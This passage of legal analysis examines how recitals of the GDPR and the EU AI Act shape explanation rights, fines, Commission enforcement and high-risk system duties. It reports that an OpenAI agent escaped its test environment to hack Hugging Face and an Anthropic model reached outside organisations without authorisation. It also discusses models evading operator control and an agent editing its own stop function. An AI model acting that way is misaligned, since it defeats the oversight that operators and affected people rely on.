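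Trade secrets were the agency's main defence. Article 15(4) protects the rights of others, but its text concerns the right to a copy of one's data. Recital 63 protects trade secrets in connection with access generally, but adds that this should not lead to a refusal to provide all information. The CJEU relied on both parts of the recital and on Article 23, which requires any restriction to be necessary and proportionate. A company that claims secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court therefore rejected an Austrian rule that normally excluded access when it would compromise a trade secret, because national law cannot fix the outcome of that balancing in advance.

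So a recital also helped the companies, whose textual basis for secrecy would have been thinner without it. Since the right depends on a request for access, limits on such requests also affect it. Mondaq reports that in November 2025 the Commission proposed letting companies refuse access requests, or charge a fee, where they have reasonable grounds to think that someone is abusing the right.

### Who was right in 2017

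Wachter and colleagues were right that Recital 71 created no right to an explanation and that Article 22(3) did not expressly contain one. They were also right that companies need not disclose their algorithms, and that any right would cover only fully automated decisions with significant effects. They were wrong to read Article 15 as requiring only a general description of the system, a limit the Court did not adopt. However, they had identified the two arguments that the Court combined, one based on the right to contest a decision and the other on Article 15.

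Selbst and Powles correctly located the right to an explanation, and the Court's reasoning closely resembles theirs, including its use of translations and the link it draws between explanation and contesting a decision. The judgment also supports Malgieri and Comandé's reading of the articles as a system. The Court held that trade secrecy can limit an explanation, but that the company doesn't decide by how much.

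The court did not address the drafting history, which had seemed the best evidence against the right. Companies that want to resist an expectation in the AI Act's recitals should therefore be careful about arguing that the Parliament asked for a binding version and failed to get it, because a court can read an expectation that negotiators removed from one article into another if the second article's wording is broad enough.

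That condition is hard to meet. The right to an explanation was based on a provision that already required "meaningful information", and other GDPR rights would have been of little use without an explanation. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects personal data, which favours a broad reading. The AI Act's Recital 27, which encourages transparency in systems that are not high-risk, has much less support. Recital 110, on loss of control, has a broad basis in the definition of systemic risk, but no individual right depends on reading that definition to include loss of control.

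The GDPR became law in 2016, but the Court of Justice did not settle whether it entitles people to an explanation of a particular automated decision until 2025. For almost nine years, companies could plausibly argue that they owed no one such an explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Legislators put a right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act. The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include one, but the Parliament added it in 2023 and it survived the negotiations. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as a credit scoring system, unless the system is for critical infrastructure.

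| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of decision | Based solely on automated processing | Based on the output of a listed high-risk system, even if a person decides |
| Required effect | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who must explain | The controller | The deployer |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision |

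Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. Since *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the GDPR covers most fully automated decisions about people, so Article 86 matters mainly when a person decides with the help of AI. If a recruiter rejects a candidate after reading a system's ranking, the GDPR right may not apply, but Article 86 can. The candidate may have to wait, however, because the rules for Annex III systems don't apply until December 2027.

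Article 86 would be harder to apply to CK's situation than the GDPR, because the phone company refused the contract but the credit agency ran the system. A court would have to treat the score as the agency's own decision, as the CJEU did in *SCHUFA*, or treat the phone company as a deployer of a system it never operated. For now, this problem does not arise under the GDPR, because the agency already owes the explanation.

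Article 86 also has a recital that could narrow it. The article covers decisions taken "on the basis of" a system's output, while Recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. If a bank's staff gave an AI credit score a third of the weight in each loan decision, a rejected applicant could rely on the article's broader wording and on the *TX* judgment. The bank could answer that "on the basis of" is vague enough for a recital to explain, whereas the recital in *TX* would have added a condition that the article lacked.

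## Whether anyone can be fined, or protected, on the strength of a recital

If the bank loses the argument over Recital 171 and a court holds that it owed the rejected applicant an explanation, the bank has infringed Article 86, and an authority may want to fine it. The fine would be for breaching the article, because no authority can fine a company under the AI Act for disregarding a recital alone. A recital can still help to show that a company breached an article. It can also protect a company, which may avoid a fine for breaking the rules if it relied on a recital.

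### Penalties need a clear legal basis

In the late 1980s the Commission paid private suppliers to deliver food aid. If a supplier delivered late, the governing regulation let the Commission keep part of the supplier's deposit when releasing it. The Commission also deducted money from the price it owed. In *Haniel Spedition GmbH v Commission of the European Communities* (1991), the European Court of Justice annulled such a deduction because a penalty, even a non-criminal one, needs a "clear and unambiguous legal basis". The Court had already applied this rule in *Könecke v BALM* (1984) and repeated it in *Vandemoortele* (1990), another food aid case.

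The food aid regulation penalised lateness only through the deposit, and that was not a sufficient legal basis for any other penalty. A recital cannot penalise anything, so it is even less adequate as a basis. The requirement of a legal basis protects people only against penalties, however. Casa had to return its storage aid because it had never met the conditions for it, and recovering such aid is not a penalty.

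Article 49 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits convicting anyone for an act that was not an offence at the time. The Court applies this principle to competition fines too, although EU legislation classes them as non-criminal. Companies often invoke it against vague rules, arguing that they could not have known what the rules required.

The Court rejected that argument in *AC-Treuhand* (C-194/14 P, 2015). A Swiss consultancy had organised meetings and handled data for cartels among makers of plastic additives. It sold no additives, and no EU court had ruled on a consultancy in its position. The Commission imposed two fines of 174,000 euros each. Advocate General Nils Wahl thought the treaty's ban on anti-competitive agreements did not cover the consultancy, but the Court upheld the fines. The Court held that it was enough for the firm to be able to foresee the result, if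 necessary with legal advice, and that professionals are expected to take special care. The Court was similarly strict in *Lundbeck* (C-591/16 P, 2021), where a drug company had paid rivals to delay cheaper copies of an antidepressant.

Foreseeability is a low bar if an Advocate General can misjudge the scope of a rule that the Court considers foreseeable. A recital lowers it further, because a company can hardly call a reading of an article surprising when the legislature spelled it out in the same document. The argument is weaker where no wording in the article could support the recital's reading, because a competent lawyer would have cited *Casa* and advised the client that it had no duty.

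### What the penalty articles cover

Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reprints the amended penalty articles. Together with the new Article 75c, which the European Parliament and Council inserted in 2026, they set these ceilings:

| Provision | Conduct | Maximum fine (the higher amount applies) |
|---|---|---|
| Article 99(3) | Breach of the prohibitions in Article 5 | 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
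| Article 99(4) | Breach of listed duties, including those of providers (Article 16), deployers (Article 26) and transparency (Article 50) | 15 million euros or 3% |
| Article 99(5) | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 7.5 million euros or 1% |
| Article 75c(4) | Breach of any applicable provision, an order or a binding commitment, in cases the AI Office handles | 15 million euros or 3% |
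| Article 101 | Breach of the relevant provisions, or of certain requests, by providers of general-purpose models | 15 million euros or 3% |

Under Article 99, the lower amount applies to small and medium-sized companies. National authorities normally enforce that article, but the AI Office has exclusive power over some systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

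The list of articles in Article 99(4) includes no recitals. It also omits Article 86, so the bank's penalty would depend on national law. Article 99(1) requires member states to lay down penalties for "any infringement" of the Act. The 2024 version, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter XII*, referred to "infringements".

An authority that wanted to fine a company over a recital would have to rely on the broadest wording. Article 75c covers "any applicable provision", including provisions not listed in Article 99(4), and Article 101 covers "the relevant provisions of this Regulation". Could a recital be a provision? The argument fails for these reasons:

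1. A company can infringe only a duty, and the Court held in *Casa* that a recital cannot itself be a rule.
2. The Act's own explanation of the fines refers to duties. Under Recital 169, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 169*, fines should enforce the "obligations on providers" of general-purpose models.
3. Even if "provision" could stretch to a recital, this would be a doubtful reading, and a doubtful reading is not a clear and unambiguous basis for a penalty.

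The decision must therefore identify an article and explain how the company breached it. The authority can use the recital to work out what that article required. The Court of Justice decides for itself what the article means, and it has unlimited jurisdiction over fines that the Commission imposes, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

### A fine worked through

Suppose a provider with an annual turnover of 2 billion euros belongs to a group with a turnover of 50 billion, and offers a general-purpose model with systemic risk. The provider tests whether the model could help people build weapons, but never whether it might evade its operators' control. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Suppose also that the Commission interprets this duty, in light of Recital 110, as covering loss of control, and that the Court later agrees.

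Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission must first show that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". Recital 110 also helps the Commission show this, since the provider cannot easily claim that nobody had warned it of the danger. The provider then receives preliminary findings and, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, counted from the end of the breach if the breach is continuing. Each step in its investigation restarts this period, up to a limit of ten years.

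The ceiling is 60 million euros if only the provider's turnover counts, and 1.5 billion if the group's does. The GDPR's Recital 150 settled this question for data protection fines, but the AI Act has no equivalent recital. For fines under Article 99, which uses the word "undertaking", the 2026 amendments are a good substitute. Article 75 now refers to providers "forming part of the same undertaking", which makes sense only if an undertaking can include several companies. Article 101, however, refers to providers and "their" turnover. The Court might still choose the group's turnover so that fines deter large groups, but the rule on clear legal bases favours the lower figure.

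Whichever ceiling applies, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the provider made under a code of practice. If the provider had instead done everything the articles require and ignored only the principle of environmental well-being in Recital 27, the Commission would have no breach to punish.

### Relying on an exemption that appears only in a recital

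Since 2 December 2026, Article 5(1)(ba) has prohibited using an AI system to generate realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts without that person's explicit consent. According to Recital 12 of the 2026 amending regulation, the ban does not preclude exceptional use for diagnosis or treatment when the patient cannot consent, for instance in an emergency. No article repeats this exception. Suppose a private hospital group uses AI to reconstruct images of an unconscious patient's pelvis, and a relative complains to the authority.

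The hospital's textual case is weak. The article requires consent, and *Nilsson* rules out a derogation that appears only in a preamble. The next point of Article 5, which bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material, expressly excepts cases where national law provides a defence, so the legislature knew how to write an exception. The hospital's best textual argument is Article 5(1a), which prohibits use only where the deployer's purpose is to generate "such material". A surgeon's purpose is to treat a patient. The Charter's protection of life also favours the hospital, and Recital 11 describes the target of the ban as sexual violence and abuse. A court would probably find a way to accept the exemption. If it did not, the hospital could be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher. For a group with a turnover of 600 million euros, the maximum would be 42 million.

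The hospital might then plead legitimate expectations, the principle that authorities must honour clear assurances they have given, but the plea would not help. Although a recital is public, specific and comes from the legislature, the Court held in *Agroferm* (C-568/11, 2013) that nobody can rely on this principle against an unambiguous provision of EU law. The plea therefore fails if the court has already found the article clear. If the article is unclear, the hospital can use the recital to interpret it and does not need the plea.

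Lack of fault is a more promising argument against a fine. Article 99(7) lists the "intentional or negligent character" of a breach only as a factor to consider, but in *Deutsche Wohnen* the Court read a similar factor in the GDPR as making fault a condition of any fine. A company is at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct infringed the rules, and ignorance of the law is no excuse.

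*Schenker* (C-681/11, 2013) shows how hard this defence is. Austrian freight forwarders had fixed prices after a law firm told them that their agreement was lawful and a national court treated it as a minor cartel. The Court of Justice held that neither the advice nor the national court's decision protected them from a fine. An authority could add that a good lawyer would have warned the hospital about *Nilsson*. But neither the law firm nor the national court had the power to decide what EU law prohibited. The hospital's assurance came from the body that wrote the ban, and the text introducing the ban covered exactly the hospital's situation, so it would be odd to call a doctor negligent for believing it.

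The rule that penalties need a clear legal basis supports the same conclusion. A recital cannot change the meaning of Article 5 where the article is clear, but if the legislature states in the same document that some conduct is lawful, it has given poor warning that the conduct will be punished. No judgment settles this point for recitals. The argument seems sound because the rule restricts punishment without changing the article's meaning, so accepting it would not contradict *Nilsson*.

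Even if the hospital was negligent, the authority must weigh the purpose of the system, the harm suffered and any mitigating factors before deciding whether to impose a fine. Competition law offers a precedent for restraint. In 2014 the Commission found that Motorola had abused its patents against Apple but imposed no fine, because no EU court had ruled on the issue and national courts disagreed.

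If the exemption failed, the most likely outcome would be an order to stop, without a fine. The firm that sells exam-monitoring devices relying on Recital 39 is in a better position because that recital explains an ambiguous word. If a court preferred the unit-by-unit reading, the firm would have a strong defence for devices it had already sold, but it would have to make later ones comply or stop selling them.

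### Orders, commitments and requests for information

An order to take specific measures is not a penalty. An authority needs a legal basis for it but doesn't have to prove fault, so a disputed reading of an article is likely to have practical effects through orders sooner than through fines. If the AI Office finds that a company has breached the Act, it can issue such an order under Article 75c(3). A company that disobeys can be fined for doing so, and it can no longer argue that the duty was vague. If the AI Office had used a recital to interpret an open-ended article, the order would make that interpretation an instruction to the company. The company could still challenge the order before the Court of Justice.

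Commitments go further because they don't have to match the articles. During an investigation, the maker of a chatbot might offer to let outside experts test it, even though no article explicitly requires this. The AI Office can make that promise binding under Article 75b, and the company can then be fined up to 3% of turnover for breaking it. The legal basis is then an article and the company's own promise, so it no longer matters that the idea came from a recital.

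The rules for general-purpose models are less complete. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Commission can make a provider's commitments binding if they address a systemic risk. Article 101 doesn't list breach of such a commitment as a ground for a fine, although the Commission can reopen proceedings. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* describes a gap in another power. The Commission can tell providers to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and legal representatives, but the provision doesn't mention Article 55, on systemic risk.

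The Commission can demand mitigation of systemic risks if its own evaluation of a model raises a serious and substantiated concern. Recital 110 may matter here, because this power depends on what "systemic risk" means. The Commission can also restrict, withdraw or recall the model where that is necessary and appropriate. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only on a preliminary finding that the provider has infringed the Act.

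Recitals matter most when the Commission requests information. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information* reproduces the rule that lets the Commission request any information necessary to assess a provider's compliance. It could ask whether outsiders had tested a model, even if no article required outside testing, because the answer bears on whether the provider evaluated the model properly. A provider that refused to answer, or answered falsely, could be fined under Article 101(1)(b). So the Commission can penalise a company for concealing conduct that it might not be able to penalise directly.

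### Claims in national courts

The AI Act gives victims no general right to damages. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, which leaves other remedies intact. Recital 16 of the 2026 amending regulation likewise confirms that people can still use national law to protect their image, privacy and dignity against AI-generated intimate material, but it creates no new rights.

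EU law can sometimes require national courts to hear private claims based on a regulation. In *Muñoz* (C-253/00, 2002), a Spanish grape grower sued competitors in England for selling grapes under the wrong variety name, and the Court held that traders must be able to enforce EU quality standards through such suits. Whether the same applies to the AI Act's safety duties is untested. Consumer associations have a clearer route, because Article 110, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the Act to the list of laws they can enforce through collective actions. These actions also require a breach of a provision, so an association that could cite only a recital would lose.

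A recital may carry more weight in an ordinary negligence claim than before a regulator. National law already imposes the duty of care, so the claimant needs to prove only what a careful company would have known and done. A provider whose model caused damage by evading its operators would struggle to call that danger unforeseeable when Recital 110 had described it in 2024. The EU's new product liability directive, which covers software put on the market after 9 December 2026, requires courts to consider reasonably foreseeable use and relevant safety requirements when they decide whether a product was defective. A recital is not a safety requirement, but here too it can be evidence of what a manufacturer should have foreseen.

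### How the Commission has used its powers since August 2026

The European Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission says it prefers technical discussions with providers and reserves its formal powers for cases where those are not enough. But the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55.

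Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, notes that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Under the 2026 rules on AI systems, a company may decline to answer a simple request but risks a fine if it answers falsely. Article 101 makes no such distinction for models and allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91. A provider that ignored such a request because of its title would take a considerable risk.

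That summer, an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not previously threatened a recall over specific incidents.

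Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office sent both companies requests after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked in November for further information on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, how the companies had changed their safety practices, and reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

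Uuk also describes an open letter in which civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. The groups pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Accounts published by early December described no fine, no formal order and no request that cited a recital.

The Commission may not have needed to cite a recital. External evaluation, one of Virkkunen's three topics, is not mentioned in Article 55, which requires providers to evaluate and adversarially test their models but does not specify who should do it. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing "as appropriate". The Commission can ask about such testing under Article 91 without taking a position on whether the Act requires it. It would have to take a position only if it went on to find an infringement.

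## High-risk and prohibited AI systems: which safety expectations bind

Whether a provider must involve outsiders is also an open question for high-risk systems, such as tools that rank job applicants. Under Recital 65 of the AI Act, a provider should involve experts and external stakeholders, when relevant, in choosing its safety measures. Article 9, which imposes the duty to manage risks, doesn't mention them. The three-step test drawn from the Court of Justice's case law (anchor, derogation, wording) applies to this expectation.

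When the European Parliament and Council amended the AI Act in 2026, they left Articles 9, 13, 14 and 15 unchanged, which contain the main requirements on risk management, instructions for use, human oversight and robustness. They changed the definition of a safety component, which helps determine which systems are high-risk, and added rules to Articles 5, 6 and 42. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), has footnotes pairing new definitions with the recitals that explain them.

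Articles 9 to 15 don't apply to any high-risk system until December 2027. Until then no authority can penalise a breach, and a judge could interpret them only in a dispute about something else, such as a contract. The Act's definitions and original prohibitions have applied since February 2025, so early case law on the recitals is more likely to concern those.

The table sorts the main expectations. Recitals marked 2026 belong to the amending regulation.

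| Recital | Anchor provision | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65: manage risks throughout the system's lifecycle | Article 9(2) | Stated in an article | The article uses nearly the same words |
| 65: involve outside experts and stakeholders | None | Stands alone in a recital | Article 9(5) covers the same step and omits consultation |
| 65: no extra training of the system against misuse | Article 9(2) and (5) | Explains an open article | The article is unclear on how far measures must address misuse |
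| 72: illustrative examples in instructions | Article 13(2) | Explains an open article | "Clear" and "comprehensible" can call for examples |
| 72: a language deployers understand | Article 13(2) | Explains an open article | "Comprehensible" covers language |
| 73: constraints the system cannot override | Article 14(1) and (4) | Explains an open article | Nobody can effectively oversee a system that can disable its controls |
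| 73: two people confirm a biometric match | Article 14(5) | Stated in an article | The article has the same rule, with exceptions |
| 75: safe interruption when something goes wrong | Article 15(4) | Explains an open article | The article mentions fail-safe plans only as an option |
| 76: protection against attacks such as data poisoning | Article 15(5) | Stated in an article | The article names the main attacks |
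| 77: compliance through the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products | Article 42(3) | Stated in an article | Legislators added the rule in 2026 |
| 55: cybersecurity components are not safety components | Articles 3(14) and 6(1b) | Explains an open article, but sometimes conflicts | Fails where a malfunction would itself endanger people |
| 18: fatigue detection is not emotion recognition | Article 3(39) | Explains an open article | Fatigue is not ordinarily an emotion |
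| 7 (2026): optimisation tools have no safety function | Articles 3(14), 6(1a) and 6(1b) | Explains an open article, but sometimes conflicts | Covers only half of the definition |
| 12 (2026): when safeguards against abusive images are adequate | Article 5(1a) | Explains an open article | "Adequate" and "reliably" are open words |
| 13 (2026): testers may check for child abuse material | Article 5(1)(bb) and (1a) | Explains an open article | The main exception depends on national law |

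### Risk management and outside stakeholders

*Recital 65* and *Article 9*, as published online by the European Commission, overlap heavily. Both describe a continuous, iterative process that covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article is stricter in places. It requires providers to test a system before selling it, against metrics and thresholds they have set in advance, while the recital doesn't mention testing.

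Only the recital mentions consulting outsiders, and it does so for the stage when a provider identifies "the most appropriate risk-management measures". Article 9(5) regulates the same stage. It requires the provider to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, to control those it cannot eliminate, and to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training, but it does not require consultation. The case closely resembles *Puppinck*, in which the Court refused to add a procedural step that a recital mentioned and the matching article omitted.

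Article 9(5) also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but this wording is weak support for a duty to consult third parties. Because it doesn't specify who must judge the risk, an authority could argue that the people exposed to it should have a say. However, the whole article addresses the provider's own process.

Consultation can still matter indirectly. Suppose a company sells an exam-monitoring system without asking disabled candidates about it, and the system reports a candidate's involuntary movements as cheating. The company has probably breached its duty to identify foreseeable risks, especially since Article 9(9) requires providers to consider vulnerable groups. The breach would be the missed risk, so a company that had found the problem without outside help would have complied.

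Recital 96 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has a weaker version of the same idea. Deployers that must assess a system's impact on fundamental rights "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations. Article 27, which requires the assessment, doesn't mention them. The difference between "should" in Recital 65 and "could" in Recital 96 has no legal effect if no article supports either recital.

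Recital 65 also helps providers. Under it, measures against foreseeable misuse should not require "specific additional training" of the AI system, and such training is encouraged only as necessary and appropriate. This looks like a derogation from Article 9(5), which requires providers to reduce risks through design and development as far as technically feasible, because training is part of development.

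Read alone, Article 9 is unclear about whether providers must mitigate misuse or only evaluate its risks. Article 9(2)(d) requires measures against the risks identified under point (a), which covers only use for the intended purpose. Misuse appears in point (b), which requires providers to estimate and evaluate its risks. But Article 9(5) refers to risks identified and evaluated under all of paragraph 2, including point (b). Recital 65 supports a compromise, in which providers must mitigate misuse but need not retrain the system to do so.

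Suppose some schools use the exam-monitoring system in ordinary lessons, where it mistakes conversation for cheating. The provider could restrict the system to scheduled exams and warn schools against other uses, and under the recital it need not retrain the system on classroom recordings. But if only retraining worked, an authority could argue that the recital would then excuse a risk the provider could feasibly reduce. The words "as far as technically feasible" and the Court's reluctance to let recitals widen exceptions to protective rules would both support the authority.

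### Instructions for use

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and comprehensible to deployers. The European Commission's *Article 13* lists what they must contain "at least", including the system's accuracy, foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous, and human oversight measures. *Recital 72*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers many of the same points but adds that providers should include illustrative examples where appropriate, such as examples of the system's limitations or of uses the provider rules out.

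Recital 72's expectation that instructions include examples is easier to defend than consultation under Recital 65, because Article 13(3) lists what the instructions must contain "at least". The absence of examples from that list therefore doesn't suggest that legislators rejected them. The expectation also has a basis in the requirement that information be clear and comprehensible. If a bank's staff could not work out from an error rate alone when to distrust a credit score, an authority could find that the instructions were not comprehensible and cite Recital 72 for the obvious remedy of adding examples. A provider whose instructions were clear without examples would have complied, and could point out that the article also requires instructions to be concise.

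Under Recital 72, providers should also consider the needs and foreseeable knowledge of the "target deployers". This settles whose understanding counts, which the article leaves open. Instructions that a specialist radiographer can follow may be adequate for a scanner sold only to hospitals but inadequate for a tool sold to small employers.

Article 13's requirement that instructions be "comprehensible" plainly covers their language, so Finnish instructions would not satisfy it for a Portuguese hospital. The recital adds that the member state concerned determines which language deployers can easily understand, but Article 13 gives member states no such power. A government that insisted on Dutch instructions for a bank whose staff worked in English would need another legal basis, which laws on particular products, such as medical devices, often provide.

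### Human oversight

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, oversight should be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Under Article 14(4), the people overseeing the system must be able, as appropriate, to interrupt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure".

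Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73* contains a more specific safeguard. Where appropriate, oversight measures should guarantee that a system has built-in operational constraints that "cannot be overridden by the system itself", and that it responds to its human operator. No article mentions self-override, but the recital easily passes the test. Oversight is hard to describe as effective if an AI agent can edit the software that runs its own stop function, because its operators can then interrupt it only while it leaves that function alone.

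Recital 73 of the EU AI Act says that, where appropriate, a high-risk system should have built-in constraints it cannot override and should respond to its human operator. Few recitals address loss of control over a high-risk system, and this one is firmly supported by Article 14. The duty should be strictest for systems that act with little supervision and have access to their own settings. It adds almost nothing for a credit-scoring model that only returns a number. Article 14 already adjusts every measure to the risk, so "where appropriate" limits the safeguard to systems that need it and does not make it optional for those systems.

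The rule on biometric identification, by contrast, is in the articles. Article 14(5) prohibits a deployer from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with an exception for some police and border uses. According to *Recital 73*, the two people can come from one or more entities. An airport could therefore ask its own employee and a security contractor to check a match, because the article doesn't require them to have the same employer.

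The 2026 amendments to Article 4, on AI literacy, could cause confusion here. The article used to require providers and deployers to ensure, to their best extent, that staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. It now requires them only to take measures to support the development of that literacy, and adds that "this obligation" doesn't require them to guarantee any specific level for any individual. But under Recital 91 of the original Act, deployers should still ensure that the people who oversee a high-risk system have an adequate level of AI literacy.

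The older recital still carries weight because it relates to a different provision, Article 26(2), which legislators did not amend. That article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A hospital that put an untrained clerk in charge of a diagnostic system could not rely on the softer Article 4, whose disclaimer concerns only the obligation in that article.

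### Robustness and cybersecurity

Recital 75 suggests mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its own operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves predetermined limits. Article 15(4) requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which providers may achieve through redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Both texts treat automatic shutdown as optional, so a provider can choose another method. But if it has no safeguard at all, the recital makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected one.

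The recital also lists unexpected situations among the causes of harmful behaviour, alongside the errors, faults and inconsistencies named in the article. This matters because an AI system can fail without being defective in the ordinary sense. For example, a system trained on adult patients might give dangerous advice about a child even though every component works as designed. A court could still call that advice an error that occurs within the system, so the article can be read to cover such cases too.

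Article 15(5) lists most of the attacks in Recital 76. They include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with training data, and adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model fail. Under Recital 76, providers should also take account of the underlying computer infrastructure as appropriate. The article requires solutions appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and that requirement is broad enough to cover an insecure server.

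The rule in Recital 77 now also appears in binding articles. Under the European Commission's *Recital 77*, providers of high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for products with digital elements, can show that they meet the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements by meeting that law's essential requirements. When legislators adopted the AI Act in June 2024, it had no article containing this rule, and they had not yet adopted the Cyber Resilience Act, whose Article 12 later supplied it. The 2026 amendments added the rule to Article 42(3) of the AI Act, which Recital 19 of the amending regulation explains as a way to make the connection between the laws more visible. Providers therefore no longer need to rely on Recital 77, but they have to meet the conditions in Article 12.

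### When an efficiency tool is a safety component

Under Article 6(1), an AI system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a product covered by listed EU laws and an independent body must assess that product. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) explain this rule by citing Recital 47, which refers to the harm that AI can do to people's health and safety when it operates as a safety component.

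Under Article 3(14), a component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, or if its failure or malfunctioning endangers the health and safety of persons or property. In 2026 legislators specified that a component has a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate such risks. Recital 7 of the amending regulation adds that this doesn't include systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

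Suppose a manufacturer sells gas boilers with an AI controller that adjusts the burner to save fuel. Gas appliances are among the listed products, and an independent body must examine a new type of boiler. The controller's purpose is efficiency, so it has no safety function under either the article or Recital 7. But a malfunction could make the burner produce carbon monoxide.

The controller is high-risk, although a manufacturer that read only Recital 7 might conclude otherwise. Article 6(1a) seems to support that conclusion, since it excludes systems used solely for "non-safety related aspects" of performance optimisation and similar functions. But Article 6(1b) provides that, notwithstanding this exclusion, systems whose failure or malfunctioning would endanger health and safety "shall qualify as safety components". The manufacturer must therefore meet the requirements for high-risk systems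 from August 2028.

Recital 7 doesn't weaken Article 6(1b). Its sentence about performance optimisation explains the term "safety function", which belongs to the first alternative in the definition, whereas the boiler controller qualifies under the second. On this reading, the two texts are consistent. A company's argument that the recital excludes every optimisation tool, including dangerous ones, would fail at the second step of the test, because the recital would then permit what the article forbids.

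The recital helps the manufacturer with less dangerous features. Under its last sentence, an AI system does not have a safety function just because it operates in a regulated product. A boiler's voice assistant, for example, would be outside the high-risk rules if a failure meant, at worst, that the owner had to press a button. The provider determines the intended purpose, but not simply by choosing a label. Sales materials also count under Article 3(12), so a brochure promising that the controller prevents carbon monoxide leaks would give it a safety function.

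Recital 7 favours stricter regulation on one point. If the controller could fail only by turning off the heating in winter and letting the pipes burst, it would endanger property but perhaps nobody's health. Article 3(14) covers danger to property, while Article 6(1b) mentions only "health and safety". Recital 7 describes the target as systems that could have an adverse impact on persons "or property", so an authority could argue that the new paragraph was not meant to remove property from the definition.

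Neither the recital nor the articles settle whether other safeguards count. If the boiler had a separate detector that shut off the gas, the manufacturer could argue that a failure of the AI would not endanger anyone. An authority could answer that the component's failure should be assessed without regard to other safeguards.

The same analysis won't apply directly to factory robots. The 2026 amendments moved machinery to a group of products for which the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by August 2028. The AI Act's recitals on risk management and oversight will then explain robot makers' duties only indirectly, by showing what those requirements are supposed to reflect.

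### Cybersecurity components

Annex III makes AI systems high-risk if providers intend them as safety components in managing critical infrastructure, such as water or electricity supply. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, components meant solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components, but no article repeats this exclusion.

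The Commission has adopted the exclusion in draft guidelines, which it opened for comment until 23 July 2026 (European Commission, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*). According to McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, the draft distinguishes safety components from cybersecurity components and also excludes optimisation systems with no direct protective function. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* uses the same recital to include an AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre. The draft dates from May 2026, before legislators adopted Article 6(1b).

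If a water company's AI tool simply alerts staff to intruders in its computer network, its failure is dangerous only if an attacker strikes and the staff miss the attack. The word "endangers" in Article 3(14) can reasonably mean a more direct danger, and Recital 55 refers to failures that might "directly" lead to risks. The recital therefore interprets a word that is open to more than one reading, and its exclusion of components used solely for cybersecurity is likely to hold.

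If a tool automatically disconnects pumps when it suspects an attack, a false alarm could stop the treatment of drinking water, even though the tool's only purpose is cybersecurity. Article 6(1b) makes a system a safety component if its malfunction would endanger health. The company could still rely on the word "intended" in Annex III, but a 2024 recital is weak support against a 2026 article that describes the situation so closely.

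### Fatigue detection

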